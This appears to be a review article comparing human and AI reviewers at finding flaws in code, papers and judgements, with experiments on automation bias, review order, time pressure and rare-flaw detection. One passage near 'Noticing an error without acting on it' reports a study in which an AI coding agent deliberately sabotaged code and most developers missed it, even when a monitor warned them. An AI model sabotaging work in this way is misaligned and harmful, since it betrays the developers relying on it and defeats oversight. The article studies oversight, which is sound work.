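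The test set has some faults. People with graduate training in machine learning examined 210 pairs, and the researchers estimate from their verdicts that 86% of all the pairs contain a real and important flaw. Of the examined pairs that the three strongest models in an earlier comparison had all failed, only 66% were valid, so some of the models' apparent mistakes may have been reasonable. The researchers had also removed many easy pairs, which makes the scores lower than on a more ordinary mix.

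### Natural bugs in real code changes

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) used natural bugs instead of planted ones. It collected 1,000 code changes from 98 open-source projects, each with a bug that a developer later confirmed. Human reviewers had caught half of these bugs before the change became part of the program, and the other half were found afterwards. The AI reviewers could explore the whole project and were not told that the change contained a bug.

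The best system, which used Claude Opus 5, named the bug in one of its first five comments in 71.9% of cases. Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, did so in 47.7%. At that pace, AI reviewers will soon do better than results from early 2026 suggest.

Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. Yang and colleagues put the human detection rate at 50%, but only because they built the test with equal numbers of caught and missed bugs. They calculate that people and Opus 5 together would catch 82.1%, the average of 100% for the bugs people had caught and 64.2% for the others. Nobody tested the two working together. The test set also leaves out any bugs that nobody has found yet.

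AI reviewers did worse on large changes and on bugs that were not visible in the changed lines. Their detection rates fell by up to 25.5% on changes from two private projects at a large company, where such bugs made up a larger share. Asking the system to explore more widely improved detection by up to 5.8% and cost only about 10% more. Using several AI agents helped slightly less and cost over five times as much. The researchers did not measure false alarms, so they can't say how many of the extra comments were wrong.

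### Comparing AI systems with people

The 71% in Litvak's psychology papers is not directly comparable to the roughly 30% of major errors that the BMJ's referees found. The papers and errors were different, and the referees were writing a general review, not trying to list every mistake. Each referee also returned one report, whereas the best AI system wrote about 51 comments per paper. If the BMJ had asked its referees for that many comments, they would surely have found more errors and raised more false alarms.

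The other AI results are also hard to compare with human ones. Bianchi's checker looked only for objective mistakes, and in the experiment-design test the AI only had to choose between two texts. The experts who examined those designs were checking the test and knew that one of each pair had a planted flaw, so their answers aren't an unaided human score.

The CriticGPT experiment avoids much of this problem because people and models reviewed the same programs, and other contractors checked both sets of reviews for planted bugs caught and false alarms. However, its models are now more than two years old, and its human reviewers made fewer comments than the models did. A fair test of current systems would give qualified reviewers and AI critics the same faulty work, allow both the same number of comments, and include some sound work to measure how often each raises false alarms.

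## Reviewers who start from an AI's findings

An AI critic's comments can point a reviewer to flaws they would otherwise miss. But checking those comments takes attention, so the reviewer may read the rest of the work less carefully. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, measured the net effect on professional developers.

The researchers planted 48 issues in six small programs, such as a maze generator and a game of tic-tac-toe, each written in both Java and Python. About seven in ten made the code harder to maintain, such as by duplicating code or making the documentation wrong. The others made the program misbehave, but the researchers avoided bugs that would crash it because those are too easy to find. Each version of a program had between one and seven issues.

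The 29 developers had a median of ten years' programming experience. They wrote 72 reviews, 24 in each of three conditions. In one condition, they started from scratch. In another, they started from a review by ChatGPT, which was then using GPT-4. In the third, they started from a review that named every planted issue and nothing else, to imitate a perfect AI critic. The researchers wrote that review themselves and had ChatGPT rephrase it, but told the developers it was machine-generated. Developers given a review could keep, edit or delete its comments and add their own.

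| | No aid | ChatGPT's review | Review naming every planted issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted issues already named at the start, average | none | 42% | 100% |
| Planted issues in the final review, median | 50% | 50% | usually 100% |
| Issues of any kind in the final review, average | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Average time | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Average confidence, out of 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

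ChatGPT's review did not measurably help developers find the planted issues. Their final reviews were longer because they kept about seven of the nine issues it typically raised, but many of these were minor. Two other developers rated the severity of the issues from 1 to 3, and the planted ones averaged 2.2, compared with 1.6 for ChatGPT's other findings. In one program, ChatGPT missed that the conversion to hexadecimal used base 8 instead of base 16, which gives a wrong result for any number above seven. In another case, it suggested adding comments to already clear code.

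The experiment had only 24 reviews in each condition, so it could have missed a fairly large effect. For a developer who would find half the issues unaided, the results are consistent with finding anywhere from about a third to two thirds of them when given ChatGPT's review.

### Where the developers looked

Developers who started from a review mostly commented on the lines it mentioned. A typical review covered about as much code in every condition, but unaided developers differed more in which parts they chose. The unaided reviews together commented on 484 different lines, compared with 371 for the reviews that started from ChatGPT's. Several reviewers who start from the same AI review will therefore tend to report the same things, and a second reviewer will add less.

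Tufano and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT's review biased the developers, who found hardly any planted issues beyond those it named. The detection rates alone don't establish this. If ChatGPT and an unaided developer found issues independently, together they would find about 71% of the planted issues (1 − 0.5 × 0.58). The developers fell well short of that, but this could also happen if ChatGPT mostly named issues that people notice anyway. Adding ChatGPT's findings to each unaided review would have helped separate these explanations, but the researchers did not report that comparison. The developers' narrower choice of lines is better evidence that the comments directed their attention.

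The developers still added about five issues of their own to ChatGPT's list, compared with the roughly eight they reported when they reviewed unaided.

An existing comment doesn't always narrow a review in this way. In the earlier experiment by Spadini and colleagues, one comment about a neglected kind of bug greatly helped reviewers find another bug of that kind, without clearly making them worse at finding others. A list of nine mostly minor issues may hint less at what else to look for, and it takes longer to check.

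### Checking the AI takes time

Neither kind of review saved time. The aided reviews took about 14 minutes longer on average, but times varied so much that the difference could be due to chance. The developers had to check even a perfect review, because they did not know it was perfect.

*AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) found a similar drawback in everyday work. In a randomised trial, an AI system wrote patches (proposed code edits) in response to reviewers' comments. Reviews took longer when reviewers could see the patches, because they felt responsible for checking them as well as the author's code. In a second trial, the patches were collapsed on the reviewer's screen but still visible to the author, and the delay disappeared.

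Tufano and colleagues recommend showing reviewers an AI review only after they have written their own. They expect reviewers to find more issues this way, but not to save time. They did not test this approach.

### Why CriticGPT helped and ChatGPT did not

Unlike Tufano's developers, OpenAI's contractors wrote more complete critiques and caught more planted bugs when they started from an AI review. But in both experiments, reviewers caught about as many planted flaws as the AI review they started from. Tufano's developers found about half the issues when the review included 42% of them, and nearly all when it included them all. Starting from an AI review therefore helped when it identified many more flaws than the person would have found alone. CriticGPT's reviews did, but ChatGPT's reviews in Tufano's experiment identified slightly fewer planted issues than developers found without them.

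Training explains part of this difference. CriticGPT was trained on planted bugs, while Tufano and colleagues asked ChatGPT for a detailed code review. But ordinary ChatGPT also beat OpenAI's contractors, so the task must have mattered too. Tufano and colleagues chose small programs that any experienced developer could follow, so their reviewers needed a model's wider knowledge less than the contractors did.

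The two studies also measured different things. McAleese and colleagues had contractors rate completeness from 1 to 7, based on whether a critique left out any clear and serious problem. The long reviews that started from ChatGPT's comments might have scored well on that scale without naming more of the planted issues. This can't fully explain the difference, though, because OpenAI's teams also did better when the researchers counted planted bugs.

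*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that AI hints help when they make an answer easier to check, for instance by narrowing a long text to one claim. A comment that names a bug makes that bug easier to check, but it doesn't help the reviewer in this way with bugs the AI critic missed.

Results from Yang and colleagues suggest that AI critics have improved a great deal since GPT-4. In a small test reported in *We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026), two versions of an AI review process found 18 and 22 of 24 planted defects. The developers in Tufano's experiment would probably have a higher detection rate if it were repeated with a current critic.

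However, newer AI critics can still miss a bug every time. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), AI reviewers caught anywhere from none to all of the planted bugs, depending on how much subject knowledge they needed beyond what the code showed. One function used the wrong method to estimate a rate between known values. In one experiment, all five AI reviews of that function missed the error, raised a concern about how the data were sorted, and declared the code correct. A person who started from one of those reviews would have had less reason to examine the faulty calculation.

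### Accepting a wrong suggestion

The perfect review in Tufano's experiment contained no wrong comments, so developers could do well by accepting everything. In *The Effect of Complexity and Provenance on Code Review Decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026), 385 participants reviewed a code change and accepted or rejected a proposed edit, which was correct in some cases and wrong in others. The researchers also varied the complexity of the code and whether a label attributed the edit to a person or an AI.

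Participants accepted more wrong edits when the code was complex. The researchers had expected this because complex code is harder to keep in mind, which makes a ready-made answer more tempting. The label had no detectable effect on people's decisions and didn't clearly change the effect of complexity. Telling reviewers that an AI wrote a suggestion may therefore do little to make them check it more carefully, although the experiment can't rule out a small effect.

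Only the label differed, so the result doesn't show whether real AI suggestions are as good as human ones. In the projects studied in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), developers adopted 16.6% of AI reviewers' suggestions and 56.5% of human reviewers'. The AI suggestions may have been worse or less relevant, so the lower figure doesn't show that developers checked them more carefully.

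It is also far lower than the share of ChatGPT's findings that the developers in Tufano's study kept. Keeping a comment in a review takes the reviewer almost no effort and leaves the work to the author, whereas adopting a suggestion changes the program.

### Whether the person or the AI should go first

Tufano's advice to have the person review before the AI has a longer history in radiology. Radiologists use some AI systems while they read a scan and others only after reading it themselves. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a guide from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, describes the evidence comparing these methods for chest scans as limited and mixed. Several studies found that using the AI during the reading was faster but slightly less accurate than using it afterward.

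Either order can be better than using no AI. *Software using artificial intelligence for nodule and cancer detection*, a systematic review of lung scan studies, found that radiologists who saw an AI's results while reading the scans generally detected more but also raised more false alarms.

Three experiments outside lung imaging compared the two orders directly. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. They saw an AI's conclusions either from the start or after recording a provisional diagnosis.

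Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, had 150 members of the public judge how likely three defendants were to be guilty. In the last case, the verdict from a supposed AI system contradicted the witness statements. All participants gave their own verdict and also confirmed or changed the AI's. Half gave their own verdict before seeing the AI's, and the rest gave it afterwards.

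In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 doctors difficult diagnostic cases and a version of GPT-4. The doctors used it either from the start or after writing down their own answers.

| | AI first | Person first |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays: findings detected | 84% | 83% |
| X-rays: false alarms | 8% | 9% |
| Criminal cases: own verdict correct, when the AI was wrong | 37% | 66% |
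| Criminal cases: correct after confirming or changing the AI's wrong verdict | 34% | 43% |
| Diagnoses: average score | 85% | 82% |

Only the difference between 37% and 66% is statistically significant. People judged the defendant much more accurately before they saw the AI's mistake, but lost most of that advantage afterward. Of the 74 people who judged first, 49 gave the correct verdict on their own, and only 32 did when they confirmed or changed the AI's verdict. Only ten adopted the AI's answer, and the remaining 32 chose "medium", the option between the AI's verdict and the one the evidence supported.

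Agudo and colleagues repeated the experiment with 260 people, more cases and clearer evidence. The AI was wrong in three of the nine cases. About 30% of participants got all three right when they confirmed or changed the AI's verdict, whichever order they had followed.

The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) compromised similarly. They made their own estimates first, then moved about halfway towards the AI's on average, and further under time pressure.

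The veterinary radiologists, by contrast, almost never changed their minds. Those who had recorded a provisional diagnosis revised only 70 of 10,560 judgements, which was about 5% of the judgements where they had disagreed with the AI. This protected them from some of the AI's mistakes, but they also gained little when it was right. Radiologists who saw the AI's conclusions from the start followed them more often, whether the conclusions were right or wrong, so the two groups had similar results.

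The doctors made better use of a late second opinion. After they saw the AI's answers, their score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%. The AI was supposed to list and comment on each point where its assessment agreed or disagreed with theirs, which may have made the differences harder to ignore. Even so, doctors who used the AI from the start scored about nine percentage points higher on this part of the task.

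Having the doctors answer first may also have made the AI less independent, because they pasted their answers into the system along with the case. In a sample of these cases, the AI's own list of diagnoses included all of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it had not seen any such answers. Everett and colleagues had told the system to analyse the case independently first, but this was evidently not enough. A team that wants an independent second opinion should run the AI review without showing it the human one.

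None of these experiments asked people to list the flaws in a piece of work, a task in which the order may matter more. Someone who has given a verdict must abandon it to follow the AI, but a reviewer who has listed flaws can add the AI's findings without giving up any of their own. Tufano's recommendation is therefore more promising for code review than the results on verdicts suggest. It still needs to be tested on code with planted flaws, including some that the AI misses, and with some false alarms among the AI's findings.

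### Noticing an error without acting on it

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) measured separately whether people noticed an AI's errors and whether they changed their own judgement. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 educational videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI's scores and reasons, said how far they agreed with each one, and could revise their own scores.

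The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They warned the experts that the AI could be wrong but did not mention the planted errors. The analysis used the 26 errors that a viewer could verify from the video.

Experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the AI's correct scores. They caught 55% of four-point errors but only 29% of two-point errors. An expert had to rate their agreement at 1 or 2 out of 5 to count as catching an error, so a doubtful expert who chose 3 counted as missing it.

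The experts rarely revised their own scores, changing 21% where the AI's score contained a planted error and 17% where it was correct. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad AI judgement without changing their rating.

An expert who rejects a wrong AI score usually has no reason to change a score they gave independently. When experts did revise their scores after seeing a planted error, only 17% of the revisions moved towards the error and away from the reference answer. That is about 11 of 312 ratings, so the planted errors did little damage.

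Reluctance to revise does more harm when the AI is right and the expert is wrong. In one biology video, the narrator placed the copying of DNA at the wrong stage of cell division. All 12 experts accepted the explanation when they scored the video alone, but the AI pointed out the error. Across the scores without planted errors, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the AI's assessment. No group rescored the videos without the AI, so some of this improvement may have come from scoring them a second time. The improvement was also smaller when the researchers used reference answers that did not draw on the AI's comments.

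In other settings, noticing a problem helps only if the person acts on it. In *Coding With "Enemy"* (2026), 94% of developers failed to notice deliberate sabotage by an AI coding agent, and when a safety monitor warned them, 56% still accepted the harmful code.

Encouraging people to overrule the AI more often would not alone solve this. Participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) rejected correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%. Richer displays of the advice changed how often people followed it but did not help them tell good advice from bad.

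Another option is for a third person to settle differences between a human and an AI, as Agudo and colleagues suggest. Dong and colleagues similarly suggest using an expert's disagreement as a signal for further review. Suppose an AI gives 100 scores, 20 of them seriously wrong, and an expert checks them as accurately as the experts in the EduPanel study. The expert would flag about 9 of the wrong scores and 8 of the correct ones. The third person would examine about 17 scores instead of 100, but would not see the other 11 wrong ones.

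## Time limits, rare flaws and payment for finding them

Reviewers in these experiments had very different amounts of time. Raters in the RLHF experiment had three minutes per question or ten per program, while OpenAI's contractors typically spent about 50 minutes on a program. Most reviewers also received work that either certainly contained a flaw or had about an even chance of containing one, and few could earn more by finding more flaws. Most of the experiments kept these conditions the same for all their reviewers, so they can't show how much the conditions matter. Most of the evidence on that comes from other sources, such as company records and laboratory searches for rare objects.

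### Reading speed and errors found

Code inspectors who read faster find fewer errors per line. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 2007) collects figures from older software inspections, including sets from Basili and Perricone and from Russell. Multiplying reading speed by errors found per line gives errors found per hour.

| | Lines read per hour | Errors found per 1,000 lines | Errors found per hour |
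|---|---|---|---|
| Basili and Perricone | 50 | 16 | 0.8 |
| | 150 | 12 | 1.8 |
| | 200 | 6 | 1.2 |
| Russell | 150 | 37 | 5.6 |
| | 450 | 15 | 6.8 |
| | 750 | 8 | 6.0 |

Russell's inspectors found nearly five times as many errors per line at the slowest speed as at the fastest, but they found about six an hour at any speed. A team that must release a particular program should therefore read it slowly, while one with far more code than it can read carefully might find about as many errors by skimming all of it as by studying a fifth of it.

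These are correlations, and finding more errors could be the cause of slower inspections, because inspectors slow down when they have errors to discuss. In Russell's figures, 1,000 lines took 6.7 hours at the slowest speed and 1.3 hours at the fastest, and the slow inspections found 29 more errors. If inspectors spent 11 minutes on each error, that alone would explain the extra time.

In *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, Kemerer and Paulk (2009) partly addressed this problem by controlling for developers' ability and other differences. They used records of two sets of programs, 371 and 246, from developers who reviewed their own work. Review speed still predicted how many defects the developers found. Developers who reviewed 200 lines an hour or less found more than half the defects in code and nearly two thirds of those in designs.

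*The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development* (2020) reports a larger contrast in five avionics projects. Developers checked their own code at over 700 lines an hour and found 14% of the defects. Colleagues then inspected it at just over 200 lines an hour and found 68%. But the inspection was also more formal and done by different people, so we can't attribute the whole difference to speed.

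NASA's records are less consistent. *Interim Report on Heuristics about Inspection Parameters* (Shull and Seaman, 2008) compared inspections that kept to the agency's recommended reading speed with those that did not. Before 1995, the inspections that kept to it found an average of 15.6 defects, and the others found 7.4. From 1995 on, the averages were 4.4 and 4.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

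NASA also advised teams to keep meetings under two hours. The 36 inspections with longer meetings found about 24 defects on average, compared with 7 for the rest. They also found more defects per page, though fewer per hour of work. These results don't show that inspectors stop finding defects after two hours, but some meetings may have run long because the documents had many defects.

Extra time may stop improving a journal review after three or four hours. *Being critical and constructive* (Akers, 2017) describes two studies with conflicting results. Reviewers who spent four hours or more wrote better reviews in one study, while quality stopped improving after three hours in the other. Both results are correlations, and a better review doesn't necessarily name more errors. The BMJ's referees spent only about two hours on each test paper, so more time might have helped them.

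### A ten-second limit for pathologists

Experiments that impose a time limit are better evidence of cause and effect, but there are few of them. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images. Each expert judged 20 images alone, then the same images two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. The researchers randomly varied which half had the countdown and whether it came first.

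| Average error, in percentage points | No countdown | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| With the AI's estimate | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| With the AI, where it led them to abandon a correct judgement | 19.4 | 27.8 |

The countdown made people slightly less accurate when they worked alone, though the evidence is weak. When they worked with the AI, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

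The third row covers cases in which the expert first put the percentage on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for a common genetic test, and then followed the AI to the wrong side. This happened in 19 of 280 judgements with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it. So time pressure didn't make experts abandon correct judgements more often, but the resulting errors were larger. With so few cases, that difference in size may also be chance.

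Pathologists normally make this estimate at a glance, so a ten-second limit may not restrict them much. The debate researchers who gave judges 60, 90 or 120 seconds also found little difference, but all three limits were very short for the task. Nobody appears to have randomly assigned reviewers of code or papers to much longer limits, such as half an hour or three hours, and compared the results. Figures such as 200 lines an hour are therefore reasonable working rules that haven't yet been proven as limits.

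### Less time for the last file

Reviewers without a time limit still have to decide how to divide their attention. Many code reviewers start at the top of the file list, which is usually alphabetical. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) tested whether a file's position affects what people find in it.

Their 106 participants reviewed a change to five short Java files. The researchers planted one bug in the first file and another in the last, and randomly chose which bug went where. One bug gave customers at membership level 2 no discount instead of the documented 10%. The other was a missing "break" command, which made the program double the shipping cost to the United Kingdom.

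| | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Missing discount | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Doubled shipping cost | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

Only the difference for the discount bug is statistically significant. With both bugs combined, participants found 57% of those in the first file and 40% of those in the last. The first file was on their screens for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1, which probably explains at least part of the gap. About three quarters of participants didn't think a file's position had affected them.

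Reviewers on GitHub, a website where developers share and review code, also comment less on later files. Fregnan and colleagues found this pattern in popular Java projects, even after accounting for the size of each file's changes. But fewer comments don't necessarily mean more missed bugs.

Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, checked which files developers later had to change to fix a bug. In 330,343 code changes, 56.7% of files listed first and 61.5% of those listed thirtieth needed such a fix. The difference is modest and may have nothing to do with reviewers' attention, because only very large changes have a thirtieth file and alphabetical order tends to put certain kinds of file last.

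A team could show reviewers the riskiest files first, as Fregnan and colleagues suggest. Two people reviewing the same change could also start from opposite ends, so that the same file doesn't get the least attention from both.

### Why people miss rare flaws

Someone who has just checked a hundred sound items may check the next one less carefully. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and have studied it mostly by asking people to find objects in images. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* summarises a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

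When targets are rare, people examine fewer objects before they give up, and they need stronger evidence before they say that a target is there. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of research on baggage screening, describes both effects. It also reports that false alarms fall along with detections, so people aren't simply getting worse at telling targets from harmless objects.

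Demanding stronger evidence can even be sensible. By Bayes' rule,

odds of a flaw after looking = odds before looking × strength of the evidence

where the strength of the evidence is how many times more likely a reviewer would be to see it if there were a flaw than if there were none. If half of all items are flawed, the odds before looking are 1 to 1, so any evidence stronger than 1 makes a flaw more likely than not. If 1% are flawed, the odds are 1 to 99, and the evidence has to be stronger than 99. A reviewer who just wants to be right as often as possible should therefore let most doubtful cases pass. That is a bad policy when a miss does much more harm than a false alarm, as in cancer screening.

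Screening programmes in North America find only three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested whether this rarity makes radiologists miss more cancers in real work. The researchers added 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 without cancer to a hospital's normal workload, spread over nine months so that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half the cases had cancer. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in ordinary work and 12% of the same cancers in the later session. Rarity may not explain the whole difference, because the radiologists may also have read more carefully when they knew it was a test.

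Making people slow down doesn't solve the problem. Wolfe and colleagues later tried several remedies, including forced delays and pairs of searchers. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only remedy that raised detection was inserting short bursts of trials in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right. These bursts also increased false alarms.

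Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list other methods that failed. Showing people which parts of an image they hadn't looked at did not make them search more thoroughly. Filming them improved detection overall but did not shrink the gap between common and rare targets. Asking them which object most resembled a target removed the gap, but they then had to pick something in every image. The gap came back when researchers then asked whether the chosen object really was a target.

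### Nine errors in one paper

Each paper in the BMJ's training trial contained nine major errors, far more than its referees would normally encounter. A reviewer who finds one bad error early may become suspicious and read the rest more carefully. If so, the trial overstated how well the same reviewer would catch errors in ordinary work.

The number of errors in a paper matters even if it doesn't affect how reviewers read. Suppose a reviewer has a 30% chance of finding any given error, independently of the others. If the paper has nine errors, the chance of finding none is 0.7⁹, or about 4%, so the author will almost certainly hear of a problem. If the paper has only one major error, the chance of missing it is 70%. The detection rate is 30% in both cases, but an editor is much more likely to publish the second paper without any warning.

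It is less clear that finding one flaw makes people look harder for the next. In the experiment by Fregnan and colleagues, 52 people found the discount bug and 50 found the shipping bug. If finding one bug had no effect on finding the other, about 25 people would have found both, and 26 did. Finding one bug apparently made reviewers neither more alert nor more likely to stop. But the experiment used only two bugs in five short files, so it is a weak test of what happens after someone finds a fatal error in a long paper.

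The large number of errors could also have lowered the BMJ's detection rates, if some referees stopped early. We don't know which effect was larger.

Reading a paper for two hours is also very different from searching an image for a few seconds, so the miss rates from visual search can't be applied to peer review. Some related evidence comes from people checking database records. Klein (2001), in *Detecting errors in data*, argues that people's expectations about the number of errors affect how well they find them, at least when they have learned those expectations from experience.

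If the same is true of people who rate AI outputs, they may miss a larger share of wrong answers as models improve and wrong answers become rarer. Raters would then catch a larger share of wrong answers in an experiment where half the answers are wrong, as in most of the debate studies, than they would at work.

### Mixing test items into real work

Employers can plant flaws in people's daily work as well as in experiments. In airport security, software called Threat Image Projection occasionally adds a picture of a gun or a bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. If the screener reports it, the system immediately reveals that the threat was fake. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard have to take more training.

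Airports use the system mainly to train and monitor their staff. Becker and colleagues tested whether such test items also help people find real targets. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls. Only 25 of 250 ordinary images contained a T. In one version, the researchers mixed in 50 more images that all contained a T, and showed students where it was after they answered. Students then found more of the Ts in the ordinary images, with no clear increase in false alarms.

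A second experiment found this benefit only for targets that appeared in the test items. Students searched for either a T or an O, and the researchers varied how often each letter appeared in the test items. Detection improved most for a letter that appeared in all of them and did not improve for one that never appeared. A third experiment tracked the eye movements of 32 students. Detection rose from 68% to 76% with test items. The students looked earlier at shapes that resembled the more common test target, but they didn't examine more objects before giving up.

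So test items seem to work mainly by teaching people what to look for, as the comment about an empty value did for code reviewers. Feedback alone does not explain the benefit. Becker and colleagues concluded from a further experiment that test items help because they make targets seem more common.

Employers can plant only the kinds of flaw they already know about, which is a problem if they want reviewers to catch convincing but wrong work. Planting mechanical bugs, such as swapped operators, might make reviewers better at spotting those bugs but no better at spotting the plausible mistakes that matter more.

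Reviewing test items also takes time. With the 50 extra images, a quarter of the images the students saw contained a target. To reach the same proportion in breast screening, a clinic would have to add about one known cancer for every three real scans. Adding fewer might still help, but these experiments don't show how few would be enough.

*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tested a version of this idea in cancer screening and found that inserting test cases did not raise detection above what a second reader achieved. This is a demanding comparison because a second reader doubles the work.

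Companies that pay people to label data also mix in items with known answers, mainly to identify careless workers. It is unclear whether this also helps careful workers find rare errors. In code review, a team would have to remove every planted bug before the program went into use.

### Paying reviewers for errors

Technology companies pay "bug bounties" to outsiders who find security flaws in their products. Malte Elson, a psychologist at the University of Bern, and colleagues brought the idea to science in 2024 with a project called ERROR. It pays reviewers to look for mistakes in influential published papers, mostly in psychology. The reviewers check each paper's code and statistics, and whether the works it cites support what it says about them.

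Part of the motivation was a 2010 economics paper that governments had used to justify cuts in public spending. Its mistakes might never have been found if a student, Thomas Herndon, had not tried to reproduce the results, according to Dementia Researcher's *Cash for catching scientific errors*. The economists admitted the errors but stood by their main conclusion. Elson argues that science can't rely on such coincidences.

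An ERROR reviewer who finds nothing earns at least $285, according to Pesquisa FAPESP's *Cash reward for finding errors in influential articles*. The fee rises to more than $1,000 for significant errors, and the reviewer earns another $2,835 if the review leads to a recommendation to retract the paper. Authors must agree to take part. They receive money for sharing their data and answering questions, and more if the reviewer finds no errors or only minor ones.

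The project aimed to cover more than 100 papers in four years, but *Pandora's Box* (2024), a news column in a psychiatry journal, reported that few authors had agreed to take part by late 2024. Reviewers were also hard to find, partly because younger researchers worried about offending senior colleagues. The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders* describes an early review in which the neuroscientist Russell Poldrack checked a paper by Jan Wessel and found errors, but none that required a correction.

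The project does not yet appear to have published overall results. The summary of a talk about it, University of Zurich's *ERЯOR*, lists estimating the costs and benefits of paying for error detection among the project's goals. The errors found would not show whether the bonus helps, because ERROR has no comparison group of reviewers on a flat fee. Nobody knows how many errors its reviewers miss, though planting a few in copies of the papers would give a detection rate. Authors who volunteer may also be more careful than those who refuse.

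A bonus can also encourage false alarms. Suppose a reviewer gets $50 for each confirmed error, and writing up an objection takes time worth $5. It then pays to report anything with more than a 10% chance of being right. If each rejected objection cost the reviewer $20, it would pay only above about 36%, because

50*p* − 20(1 − *p*) − 5 > 0

when *p*, the chance of being right, is greater than 25/70. ERROR's minimum fee means that reviewers get something even for an honest report of no errors. But they still earn more for serious errors than for trivial ones, so somebody else has to judge how serious each one is.

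A few laboratory experiments have tested incentives directly. Klein, Goodhue and Davis (1997) ran two, reported in *Can humans detect errors in data?*, and found that incentives and an explicit goal of finding errors could both change how well people checked data. The goal may matter as much as the money, since asking developers to look for vulnerabilities made a large difference in the security experiment and cost nothing.

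Money can also help when targets are rare. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards differed between targets than when all targets earned the same. But when reward favoured one target and frequency favoured another, frequency had the stronger effect. A bonus for rare flaws may therefore help, but reviewers will probably still miss some that they would catch if such flaws were common.
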